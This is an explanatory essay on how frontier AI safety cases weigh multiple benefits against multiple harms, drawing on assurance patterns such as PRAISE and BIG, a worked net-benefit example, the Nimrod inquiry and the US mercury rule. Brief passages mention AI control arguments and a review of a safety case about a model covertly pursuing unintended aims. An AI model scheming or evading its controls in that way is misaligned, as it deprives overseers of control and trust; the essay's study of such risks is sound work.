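# How safety cases weigh several benefits against several harms in release decisions

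## What a safety case is and where benefits enter a release decision

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies that run nuclear plants, offshore platforms and railways write safety cases to get a licence, and the British Ministry of Defence asks for one with all the equipment it buys. Since 2024, researchers and some AI developers have been adapting the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day.

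A developer who wants to release such a system usually claims that it is beneficial as well as safe. The developer may cite better cyber defence, faster medical research and ordinary usefulness, to be weighed against several possible harms. Each benefit offered as a separate reason for release is a *ground*. Safety cases for frontier AI mostly leave out the grounds, so someone has to weigh them either beforehand, when setting the acceptable level of risk, or afterwards, in a separate decision about whether to go ahead.

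### A short example

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) describe how a developer could argue that a model is too weak at hacking to be dangerous. The top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This is too broad to test, so the developer breaks it into narrower claims. One is that the model does not enable a technical non-expert to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The developer then turns this scenario into tasks that a laboratory can run, such as "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system. The evidence could be a test report showing that the model scored no higher than the apprentice on a set of vulnerability discovery tasks.

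The steps between these levels are the arguments, and each rests on an assumption that can fail. Splitting cyber risk into a list of scenarios assumes that the list leaves out nothing important, and replacing real attacks with test tasks assumes that a model that fails the tasks would also fail in the real world. Goemans and colleagues write such assumptions into the case as separate claims and add "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence. Attacks unlike any yet known can't be listed as scenarios and tested, so for these their template relies on monitoring after release and a commitment to revise the case when something new turns up.

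A safety case also needs a scope, the conditions under which the argument holds. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) count scope as one of four parts, along with objectives, arguments and evidence. They sketch a case for an imaginary model that anyone with a free online account can use through the developer's servers, while an AI assistant flags suspected abuse to staff. The objective is to keep the yearly chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The sketch allows for a year of expected improvement in how people prompt the model and connect it to other software. If improvement exceeds that allowance, or if access changes, the developer has to write a new case. A case written for online access does not cover publishing the model's files, because a developer can switch off a model on its own servers but cannot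 recall files that people have copied.

### Who writes it and who reads it

Buhl and colleagues describe three roles. The developer writes the case, an independent party reviews it, and a decision-maker, such as a board of directors or a regulator, uses it to approve or reject the release. The developer bears the burden of proof, so everyone else assumes the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds auditors, who follow a system through its successive versions.

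This division of labour comes from industries in which a regulator controls licensing. According to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the British nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965. Elsewhere in energy and transport, companies had traditionally assured safety by following prescribed design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a company could obey every rule without thoroughly searching for the dangers of its own plant. The safety case made the company responsible for finding the hazards and arguing that its plant was safe. Britain's offshore installations have had their own safety case regulations since 1992. Buhl and colleagues note that in nuclear power and offshore petrochemicals, the regulator must approve the case before it licenses anyone to build or operate the facility.

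In frontier AI, the decision-maker is usually the developer's own management. Google DeepMind (2025) said it would make a model with certain dangerous capabilities generally available only if a corporate governance body had approved the safety case. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes a little further by requiring companies to explain in a report on the model why they decided to proceed, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*.

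Outside readers may be unable to tell whether a safety case informed a release decision. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) describe spending about four person-months reviewing a case that Google DeepMind had published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case was meant to show that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers praised its clarity but could not establish whether Google DeepMind had used it in deciding to release the model or had written it as a research exercise. Businesses that build products on frontier models have even less information. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers do not currently give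 them safety cases for the underlying model.

### How the method reached frontier AI

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) gave the first detailed account of how a developer might justify an advanced AI system in this way. Their top claim is that the probability of the system causing a catastrophe during a set period of use is below a threshold, such as 0.1%. They sort the supporting arguments into four kinds, which they illustrate with a diamond that a robber might steal. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant (inability), because the robber is in jail (control), because the robber does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of the security firm vouches for its safety (deference to a credible adviser, who in the AI case is another AI system). They expected developers to rely on arguments further down this list as models became more capable.

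Others quickly took up the idea. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, made safety cases a research programme in 2024. It planned to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that then existed. The paper by Buhl and colleagues followed in October and the cyber template in November. Both centre on the argument that a model is unable to cause the harm in question.

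By May 2025, arguing that a model was incapable of serious harm no longer seemed enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model that would give a malicious user real help if it had no safeguards, so the whole argument depends on how much time and effort it takes to get past them. One of several criticisms of the method comes from Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering. They object that this line of work focuses too much on the moment of release and neglects the design decisions before it.

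### "Is it safe enough?" and "Is it worth the risk?"

Safeguards seldom remove all the harm that a system can do. The risk that remains is the *residual risk*. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a nuclear plant, which cannot run without some chance of a radiological spill, however small. The person safety engineers call the risk owner must either accept this risk or spend more to reduce it.

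The risk owner must decide whether a release is safe enough and whether it is worth the risk, two questions that are easy to confuse. To answer the first, they compare the residual risk with a limit. To answer the second, they compare it with what people gain from the release. A release can meet either standard without meeting the other. A pointless product with a tiny risk may be safe enough but not worth releasing. A model that would speed up the cure of a common disease may be expected to do more good than harm and still carry a risk above the limit.

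Most safety cases for frontier AI argue only that a model is safe enough, and the top claims in the following three papers don't mention benefits. In Clymer and colleagues' 2024 paper, the claim is that the chance of catastrophe is below a threshold. In the 2025 paper on safeguards, it is that the model does not raise a given class of risk above a threshold. That paper mentions that a developer who publishes a model openly might argue that the model offsets its own danger by making society more resilient, but it sets that argument aside. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's stated aim is to show that the risk of misuse is "tolerably low".

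Goemans and colleagues write that how much risk is acceptable depends on an assessment that also takes the benefits of AI into account. They treat that assessment as a value judgement for someone else to make, assume it has already been made, and so leave benefits out of their own analysis. This division of labour is reasonable, but it means that the developer must support every claim about harm with evidence, while the benefits enter through a risk limit that somebody set beforehand. If nobody records which benefits that person had in mind, a reviewer can check the whole case without learning whether those benefits were real.

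Two developers give benefits a more visible role. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still bases the decision on whether the risk is acceptable. When a model reaches a "critical capability level", at which it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards, a safety case supplements the assessment of residual risk. An internal governance function must then find the residual risk acceptable before any external release. Benefits play a smaller part. Google judges safeguards by whether they are proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation", and it may accept less than the recommended protection against model theft if it concludes that the benefits of publishing the model openly outweigh the risks.

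Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes Risk Reports that include its reasoning on whether the benefits to the world justify the risks of training or deploying its models. Its earlier policy committed it to reduce the absolute risk of its models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Anthropic dropped that commitment, arguing that a careful developer who pauses alone may leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. The release decision now depends on a comparison of what would happen with and without the release, rather than on a fixed limit.

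### Net benefit

Such a comparison needs a *baseline*, which is what would happen without the release. Clymer and colleagues use one for harm in their paper on safeguards. The developer estimates the risk if the model stays unreleased and the risk if it is released with its safeguards working, then counts only the difference. Benefits need the same treatment. If defenders would have found a software flaw anyway, finding it is not a benefit of the release.

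The choice of baseline can greatly change how much harm a model is judged to add. Google defines its critical capability levels for misuse by the harm added relative to a world without generative AI. Anthropic's example of a baseline for one of its thresholds on biological and chemical weapons is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A model may add much harm compared with either baseline but little compared with a world where similar models are already on sale.

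With the baseline fixed, the *net benefit* of an option is its total expected benefits minus its total expected harms. For an option *a*, such as a full release:

V(a) = Σᵢ Bᵢ(a) − Σⱼ Hⱼ(a)

Here Bᵢ(a) is the expected benefit of option *a* on ground *i*, and Hⱼ(a) is the expected harm of kind *j* that remains with that option's safeguards in place. "Expected" means weighted by probability, so a 1% chance of a harm of size 1,000 counts as 10. Not releasing the system is the baseline, so its net benefit is zero.

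The formula adds up all the harms, which developers rarely do. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' safety frameworks concentrate on accepting or rejecting risks one at a time. The frameworks often leave out how to judge the total. Goemans and colleagues divide an overall safety case by type of risk, and they say that someone would also have to show that several acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one.

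Grounds can support a release in two ways. A *sufficient benefit* alone exceeds the total harm of the release, so that Bₖ(a) > Σⱼ Hⱼ(a) for some ground *k*. In a *cumulative case*, no single ground's benefit exceeds the total harm, but the combined benefits do.

In an invented example, a developer has a model with three kinds of ability. Its cyber ability helps defenders repair software and helps attackers break into it. Its biology ability speeds up medical research and could also help someone make a weapon. Its general ability is useful for work such as writing and bookkeeping and does no harm worth counting. The developer can release the model to everyone or only to users it has vetted, which is one form of *restricted release*. All the numbers are fictitious, in arbitrary units, and measured relative to not releasing the model.

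| Ability | Full release: benefit | Full release: harm | Vetted users only: benefit | Vetted users only: harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cyber | 60 | 50 | 50 | 8 |
| Biology | 30 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| General work | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 115 | 70 | 60 | 10 |

Full release has a net benefit of 115 − 70 = 45. Release only to vetted users has a net benefit of 60 − 10 = 50.

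## How benefits are written into an assurance argument

In the invented example, full release has a net benefit of 45 units, but that total does not show who gains and who loses. A release with the same total could leave one group much worse off. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) sets out a way to argue about benefits and harms group by group. It uses an *assurance case*, which has the same form as a safety case but can support a claim about any property, here ethical acceptability. The paper defines deploying a system as ethically acceptable if none of the people it affects could reasonably reject the decision.

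They call their template PRAISE, short for "principles-based ethics assurance". A developer, operator or regulator fills it in for one system in one setting.

### The notation

Porter and colleagues draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the 1990s. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

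A GSN diagram shows the breakdown from broad claim to evidence as a tree. The top box is a *goal*, which despite its name is a claim, for example that a driverless taxi is acceptably safe in a given city. A *strategy* box explains each split, perhaps into one claim for each hazard, and each branch ends in a *solution*, which is a reference to evidence. Boxes at the side hold definitions and the intended use. A reader who disagrees with the conclusion can point to the box they think is wrong.

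### PRAISE and the driverless taxi

PRAISE has four main arguments, which correspond to four principles of medical ethics: do good, do no unjustified harm, respect people's autonomy, and be just. A fifth argument, on transparency, supports the others. Porter and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an imaginary taxi service that carries passengers from a city's main railway station to places within a five-mile-wide area.

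The benefit argument starts with a list of the groups that could gain and what each would gain. For each benefit, the writer must state what kind it is, give evidence of how likely it is, and judge how much it matters to the group, perhaps by asking its members. The writer also needs a plan for checking that the benefit lasts, such as continuing to measure air quality after claiming that residents will have cleaner air. Porter and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's rule that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits". Most frontier AI safety cases set no such standard for benefits.

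The harm argument follows the same steps, with severity in place of importance. The autonomy argument deals with people's control over their own lives and over the machine. The service should not manipulate or deceive people, and they should have a chance to consent or opt out. It should also respond to what they care about. For example, a passenger alone at night may not want the taxi to stop for a drunken stag party. If a taxi malfunctions, people nearby should be able to stop it or get out of its way.

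Each of the three arguments produces a table. Here are the main benefits and harms that Porter and colleagues name, arranged by group:

| Group | Possible benefits | Possible harms |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Easier and cheaper travel | Injury, anxiety, loss of privacy |
| Pedestrians and residents | Safer streets, cleaner air | Injury, anxiety, loss of privacy, bias from unrepresentative training data |
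| Taxi drivers | None specified | Loss of work |
| Workers who build and run the service | Income | Exploitation in the supply chain |
| Developer and operator | Profit | Financial, legal and reputational damage |
| City council | Efficiency, lower costs | None specified |

The justice argument sits above the other three and concerns whether this distribution is fair. It has three steps, and the taxi drivers' situation fails the first. No group may bear only risk, decision-makers must compensate any group that bears risk and gets only a minimal benefit, and no one at risk may lose too much autonomy. The developer can try to fix such problems by changing the system, its use or its surroundings. If that doesn't work, Porter and colleagues consider the deployment unacceptable, however much other groups would benefit.

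In the second step, the writer checks whether the service would entrench inequalities. Disabled people might be unable to use the taxis, and residents on low incomes might have to go further to find affordable transport.

In the third step, experts from several fields negotiate with representatives of the affected groups. They go back and forth between their intuitions, ethical principles and practical facts, adjusting the plan until everyone can endorse it without an unpalatable compromise. Porter and colleagues take this procedure, called reflective equilibrium, from the philosopher John Rawls. In the taxi example, the parties might agree on condition that the council publishes air-quality data and reconsiders the service if the air gets too polluted. The developer and operator might have to guarantee privacy, and the taxi drivers might get retraining or other work. Porter and colleagues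 want an independent person, such as an ethicist, to take part so that the richest party doesn't dominate.

PRAISE therefore handles trade-offs mostly by changing the terms of the deployment, whereas the net benefit formula compares totals. In the invented example, suppose that 30 of the 50 units of cyber harm from full release fall on small hospitals, which receive only 5 units of benefit. The net benefit is still 45, but under PRAISE the developer would have to compensate the hospitals or help them defend themselves before relying on that total.

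The pattern is still far from a usable procedure. Porter and colleagues admit that there are no settled measures for non-financial benefits, psychological harm or constraints on autonomy, and that data on the baseline may be scarce. They also leave open whether the list of groups should include, for example, miners who supply the raw materials or future generations. The list is fairly short for a taxi service in one city, but a general-purpose model could affect almost anyone.

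### What the BIG argument adds

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger structure that can include general-purpose models. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". The structure keeps PRAISE at the top and adds two levels beneath it. The middle level covers the whole system in which a model operates, including the people who work with it. The bottom level covers the models themselves, with one kind of argument for single-purpose models and another for general-purpose models.

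The top level of the assurance argument contains the benefit argument and the justice argument, where Habli and colleagues place the weighing of risks against benefits. The lower levels mainly address safety. For a general-purpose model, the claim is that its capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes, and the supporting argument adapts four categories from Clymer and colleagues, including inability and control.

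The levels let a reader trace a harm from the people it affects down to the technical work. For example, one model recommends drug doses for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A sudden change in the dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, can injure the patient. Clinicians had made large changes in 3% of cases, but the model recommended them in 35%. The developers retrained the model with a penalty for such changes, which cut the rate to 8%, still more than double the clinicians' rate. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much better the model treats sepsis in other respects. The example gives figures for the harm at every level but none for this benefit.

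Benefits sometimes appear lower in the argument, as safety requirements. In another of the paper's examples, a satellite detects wildfires. The system must identify 95% of the active fires that its instrument captures and alert the emergency services within three hours of a fire starting. Fast detection is the satellite's purpose, but a missed fire is also a hazard, so engineers can treat the benefit as part of safety. This works where people would be harmed without the benefit, but it would not work for most of the ordinary usefulness that AI developers cite.

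### One document or two

A developer can put the benefits inside the safety case, as in BIG, or in a separate document that the decision-maker reads beside it.

The main argument for separation is that it stops writers from using benefits to weaken the safety claims. Suppose the developer in the invented example has set a limit of 40 units on total harm. Full release, with 70 units, fails, while release to vetted users, with 10, passes. If the safety case excludes benefits, the writer can't use full release's 115 units of benefit to excuse the failure. PRAISE offers less of this protection than it appears to, because its harm argument rules out only "unjustified" harm, and Porter and colleagues say that overriding benefits can be one justification. A writer could therefore use benefits to defend a poor safety result before reaching the justice argument. Separation also lets reviewers stay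 within their expertise, since an expert on hacking may not know how much a model would speed up medical research.

The argument for combining the safety case and the benefits document is that the limit of 40 may already reflect expected benefits, and a reader should be able to find and dispute those benefits. Separate documents can also become inconsistent. Vetting users cuts the harm from 70 to 10 but also cuts the benefit from 115 to 60. If the safety case assumes vetting while the benefits document describes full release, a careless reader will subtract 10 from 115 and get a net benefit of 105, which neither option offers.

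A sensible compromise is to keep the harm and benefit arguments separate, then join them in a short third argument that cites both and explains the trade-off. The safety case would state the remaining harm without calling it justified, and the benefits document would cover the same options from the same baseline. This is close to the structure of PRAISE, but without the word "unjustified" in the harm argument.

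### When the writer wants the release

Either design leaves the writing to someone who may want a particular answer. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in a post to a mailing list for safety engineers that this leads to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to seek out and favour evidence for what one already believes (*NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, 2014). She thought that most published safety cases were incorrect and that their reviewers had the same bias as their writers. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) similarly reports research showing that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of the bias.

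The best-known failed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the official inquiry, found that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up the safety case, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Its executive summary describes a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

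Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, gave more detail in a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). The people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in writing the safety case, and few knew that it existed. The case left 40% of the risks without a proper solution, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. It did not address the risk that fuel could leak onto pipes at 400 degrees in a compartment with no fire suppression system. Haddon-Cave also warned that a GSN diagram, whose top goal is that the system is safe, can become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

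The Nimrod case is stronger evidence about complacency than about a developer's motives, because the aircraft had been in service for decades and nobody was trying to get a new product approved. An AI developer is also tempted to assume that its system is safe, but it earns money from the release as well. Benefit claims are especially vulnerable to bias from this financial interest, because a claim that a model will speed up medical research is also good advertising.

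Leveson proposed making companies follow fixed rules instead, and argued in another post that a required process is not open to confirmation bias because the company doesn't choose what to show the regulator. Civil aviation, which has one of the best safety records, relies on such rules. But someone has to decide whether the rules suit a new system, and that judgement can be biased too. Feakins and colleagues point out that frontier AI lacks the established standards of older industries, so fixed rules are hardly an option there yet.

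Safety engineers disagree about how serious the problem is. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, an experienced engineer who took part in the mailing list's discussion saw no systematic bias among assessors and knew of companies that submitted the same arguments under both kinds of regulation. But Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, call the criticism credible in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021). There is little evidence to settle the matter. Habli and colleagues concede in the BIG paper that industries adopt safety cases because the approach seems sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works.

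### Reviewers and counter-arguments

Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" but wanted them to be shorter and written with the people who operate the equipment. He also proposed renaming them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. British regulators kept the method and now teach how it can fail. The Office for Nuclear Regulation includes the Nimrod findings in its guide for inspectors, and *MASSC Issue 3*, the Military Aviation Authority's manual on safety cases for military aircraft, has a chapter on common pitfalls.

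The usual way to correct for a biased writer is to have an independent reviewer. QinetiQ filled that role for the Nimrod in name only, and the inquiry held it partly responsible as well. Real review takes people and time. Leveson counted about 100 Norwegian officials overseeing 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. The outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming case took about four person-months and covered one kind of harm in one model. A review that also covered benefits would take longer and need different experts.

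Another remedy is to record the objections in the case itself as defeaters, which Goemans and colleagues use in their cyber template. Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's version of the method, makes searching for defeaters a regular part of writing a case. The writer answers each defeater with evidence, changes the claim, or records the remaining doubt.

The same method works for benefits. In the invented example, the developer claims that full release brings 60 units of cyber benefit because defenders will repair more software. A defeater might be that defenders can't install repairs as fast as the model finds flaws. If testing showed that defenders would gain only 10 of the 60 units, the total benefit would fall from 115 to 65. With harms of 70, full release would go from a net benefit of 45 to a net loss of 5.

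Writers who pick their own defeaters can pick easy ones, however, so outsiders should supply some. Clymer and colleagues suggested in 2024 that reviewers read a risk case, an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases and that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. That history is a reason to be careful with the term "risk case", but it doesn't show that a written opposing case would be useless.

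Feakins and colleagues' broader criticism is that frontier AI safety cases neglect what happens before release. They argue that aircraft engines, by comparison, are safe to use because of engineering decisions throughout their development, and that tests before release are only one part of the evidence. A developer who begins the argument when the model is finished can do little more than report that it found no serious problem. Feakins and colleagues fear that this leads to "paper safety", in which the document merely confirms a decision. They also criticise the cyber template for supporting one of its claims directly with evidence, without an argument for why the evidence is enough.

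In one GSN example, the top goal is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The example divides this goal into two dangers, help with weapons of mass destruction and a model that hides its real aims, and then considers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. It leaves out benefits, but timing matters for them too. A developer that decides before training that it wants better cyber defence and has little use for advanced biology can leave dangerous biology out of the training data. If it waits until after training, it has to block an ability the model already has, and it has a reason to find benefits that justify keeping that ability.

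## Which benefits and harms are counted

A defeater can show that a benefit is smaller than the developer claims, but some benefits and harms should be left out of the total however strong the evidence for them. The rules for excluding them are to measure everything from the baseline, count nothing twice, ignore money already spent, and separate the public's benefits from the developer's own gains. Governments and courts have disputed these rules for years because including or excluding a single item can reverse the result.

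### Baselines and double counting

The baseline is the world without the release, which may differ from the world as it is today. Suppose attacks on hospital computers are rising by 10% a year. A developer releases a model that helps hospitals defend themselves, and the number of attacks stays level over the next year. A before-and-after comparison would show no benefit, even though the model prevented the rise. If attacks were already falling, the developer could wrongly credit the model with a decline that would have happened anyway.

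Double counting usually happens when one effect fits under two headings. In the invented example, the 60 units of cyber benefit from full release include prevented attacks on hospitals. If the developer also includes "more reliable hospitals" in the 30 units for medical research, it counts those prevented attacks twice. Harms can also be counted twice, as when an attack on a water company appears under both cybercrime and damage to infrastructure.

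Payments can also be double counted. Suppose customers get 25 units of value from the model's general work and pay the developer 10 units for it. Ignoring running costs, the total benefit is 25, of which customers keep 15 and the developer gets 10. Adding the payment to the 25 would count it twice.

The developer's 10 units are a real gain, but the safety case should list them separately, as the driverless taxi example does with profit. If all the harm from full release falls on other people, the public gets 105 units of benefit and 70 of harm, a net benefit of 35 instead of 45. If a developer argues that its revenue helps everyone by paying for safety research, it should count the research instead of the revenue that paid for it, and show that nobody would have done the research otherwise.

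### Side benefits and the American mercury rule

A *side benefit* is a good effect that is not the purpose of a decision. In a long dispute over American power plants, the side benefits were thousands of times larger than the part of the intended benefit that had been given a dollar value.

Power plants that burn coal or oil give off mercury, which builds up in fish and is especially dangerous to pregnant women and young children. They also emit toxic metals such as arsenic and lead. Under the Clean Air Act, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may regulate these pollutants from power plants only if it finds this "appropriate and necessary". It did so in the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards, a rule completed in 2011 and published in February 2012.

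In 2011, EPA estimated that its rule on power plant pollution would cost the plants $9.6 billion a year, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Michigan v. EPA* (2015). It valued cutting the targeted pollutants at only $4 million to $6 million a year. Adding side benefits, mainly from less fine dust, raised the total benefit to between $37 billion and $90 billion a year.

Most of the toxic metals are in the dust, so equipment that catches the dust also catches those metals. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026) explains that the agency uses a limit on dust to control the metals, which avoids testing for each one.

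The estimate of the direct benefit was also incomplete, because EPA could not put a price on all the harm these pollutants do. According to Harvard's environmental and energy law programme (EELP), EPA's scientific advisers recommended in a 2019 draft report that any new assessment cover mercury from all the fish people eat, not just freshwater fish caught for recreation.

Industry groups and 23 states challenged the rule. EPA had argued that cost was irrelevant to whether it should regulate power plants, and that it could consider cost later, when setting the limits. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument by five votes to four. Justice Scalia wrote for the majority that it would not even be rational to impose billions of dollars in costs for a few dollars in health or environmental benefits.

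The rule's defenders pointed to its side benefits, which made it look well worth its cost. The majority declined to decide whether EPA could have counted them. A court may uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave at the time, and EPA had said that these benefits were not the basis for its finding. A similar restriction would suit AI releases, because a developer that records its grounds beforehand can't later justify a bad decision by citing a benefit that played no part in it.

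Justice Kagan, writing for the four dissenters, argued that EPA had considered costs repeatedly while setting the limits. She noted that the benefits given a dollar value were up to nine times the costs and included as many as 11,000 fewer premature deaths a year.

The limits stayed in force while EPA reconsidered, and in 2016 it again found regulation appropriate and necessary. One of its two arguments weighed the costs against all the benefits, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank. Under the first Trump administration, EPA reversed the finding in its *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2020), after mainly comparing the costs with the benefits of cutting the targeted pollutants. About 99.9% of the benefits given a dollar value had come from other pollutants, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn's *EPA Reverses Appropriate and Necessary Determination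 Supporting the MATS Rule*. EPA reversed the finding but kept the limits. In March 2023, under President Biden, it restored the finding after weighing the risks to the public, including especially exposed and sensitive groups, against the costs of control. Nobody challenged that decision in court.

The current dispute is over stricter rules that EPA set in 2024. They cut the permitted dust from coal plants by two thirds, required continuous monitoring, and lowered the mercury limit for plants that burn lignite, a low-grade coal. In February 2026, under the second Trump administration, EPA repealed those changes and went back to the 2012 limits, but did not reopen the "appropriate and necessary" finding. Health and environmental groups sued in March (Volcovici, 2026, *Health, environmental groups sue EPA for rollback of mercury rule*), and a coalition of states also sued. The repeal took effect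 in April. As of August, Harvard EELP still listed the 2012 limits as reinstated.

The repeal raised a new problem, because this time EPA put no price on any of the harm. In Hart-Curran (2026), in *Final Rule Rescinding 2024 MATS Rule and Reinstating 2012 Standards*, the two official analyses stand side by side. Both cover 2028 to 2037:

| | 2024 analysis of tightening the limits | 2026 analysis of the repeal |
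|---|---|---|
| Power plants | Cost of $790 million | Saving of $670 million |
| Health effects of fine dust and ozone | Benefit of $260 million | Harm not priced |
| Climate effects | Benefit of $130 million | Harm not priced |
| Mercury and other toxic metals | Benefit not priced | Harm not priced |

EPA attributed the gaps to uncertainty. Even if it had reused the 2024 figures, the harm from the repeal would have come to about $390 million, less than the $670 million saving. This comparison is rough because the two analyses use dollars of different years. Leaving out the dust therefore did not by itself determine whether the saving exceeded the harm. But it left readers with no dollar figure for harm to compare with the saving, although EPA expected the repeal to raise mercury emissions by 23% in 2030. The groups asking EPA to reconsider call the missing health figures a "material error"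 in their *Mercury and Air Toxics Update Repeal Petition for Reconsideration* (2026).

The baseline also affected how much harm EPA counted. In 2025, President Trump had exempted many plants from the stricter limits until July 2029. EPA included those exemptions in its baseline, the world without the repeal, so the repeal appears to add little pollution before then. That is correct for judging the repeal alone. But when a government weakens a rule in two steps, its account of the second step can omit part of the harm, so a reader who wants the full effect has to add both steps together.

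### May a side benefit carry a decision alone?

In the original mercury rule, the benefit from cleaner air was enough to justify the rule by itself, since even its lowest estimate was almost four times the total cost. The benefits from reducing the targeted pollutants, at least those EPA could put a dollar value on, were far too small to justify the rule on their own.

Those who would count the benefits of reducing dust in full argue that preventing a fatal heart attack is worth the same whether the regulator was targeting dust or mercury. They can also argue that it would be odd to ignore the lives a filter happens to save while counting the deaths it happens to cause. The Supreme Court majority wrote that any disadvantage of a regulation could be a cost, including harm to health from the control equipment itself.

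On the other side, EPA argued in 2020 that Congress wrote this part of the law to reduce toxic pollutants, so the benefits of reducing them had to justify the cost. Otherwise, an agency could use a narrow power over mercury to pursue almost any policy that happened to reduce dust. The Clean Air Act has a separate programme for dust. Some of the reduction might have happened anyway under that programme, and would then belong in the baseline. If clean air is the real aim, regulating dust directly might also be cheaper.

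The argument about Congress's purpose has little force for an AI developer, which doesn't need a statute's permission for each benefit it pursues. The doubts about the baseline and cheaper alternatives still apply. In the invented example, suppose the developer says that it is releasing the model for cyber defence, so that medical research and general work become side benefits. There are three ways to do the sum for full release:

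- Count everything: 115 − 70 = 45.
- Leave out the side benefits but keep all the harms: 60 − 70 = −10.
- Leave out both the side benefits and the harms that come with them: 60 − 50 = 10.

The middle sum is the hardest to defend because it counts the biology ability's harm but not its benefit. The last sum is consistent, but it describes a model without the biology ability, which is not the model being considered for release. Counting everything is therefore the right starting point, provided the developer then checks whether it could get the side benefits with less harm another way.

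### Money already spent

The power plants had installed the equipment by the time EPA reversed its finding in 2020. Harvard EELP records that in 2018 the Edison Electric Institute, a trade group for electricity companies, joined other industry groups and unions in asking EPA to leave the rule alone because every covered plant had complied. A letter the next year warned that changing the rule could prevent companies from recovering what they had spent. Yet the reversal relied on cost estimates of $7.4 billion to $9.6 billion a year, made before most of the equipment was installed.

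A *sunk cost* is money that no decision can recover. It matters for judging whether the rule was a good idea originally, which was roughly the question EPA had set itself, but not for deciding whether plants should keep running the equipment, because switching it off would save only the running costs.

A British court had to choose between these questions in a case about nuclear fuel. British Nuclear Fuels, a state-owned company, had built a plant at Sellafield in north-west England to make MOX, a fuel that mixes plutonium and uranium oxides. Construction had cost about £470 million. Before the plant could start making fuel, European radiation protection law required the government to find that the benefits justified the harm to health. Consultants estimated that running the plant would bring a net economic gain of about £216 million, and ministers approved it in October 2001 without counting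 the construction cost.

Friends of the Earth and Greenpeace argued that ministers had acted unlawfully by ignoring the money already spent. Their appeal, *R (Friends of the Earth and Greenpeace) v Secretary of State for the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs*, reached the Court of Appeal that December. The court ruled that ministers had been entitled to ignore it.

The plant passed with the £470 million construction cost excluded. Including it would have turned the gain of £216 million into a loss of roughly £250 million, leaving no overall economic benefit to weigh against even a small amount of radiation. As a matter of economics, the court was right, because leaving the plant idle would not have recovered the money.

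A company can take advantage of this by building first and asking permission later, because the test then leaves out the largest cost, the money already spent on construction. It is better to apply the test before construction, when the company can still save that money, and again before the plant starts. The second test should still leave out the construction cost, since counting it could stop a plant whose remaining benefits exceed its remaining harms.

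The MOX plant went on to make only a small fraction of the fuel planned for it, and its owner announced its closure in 2011. That failure is evidence against the £216 million forecast, but not against the sunk cost rule. Leaving out the money already spent makes the decision depend more on predictions of future benefit, and a company eager to open its new plant is a poor judge of those.

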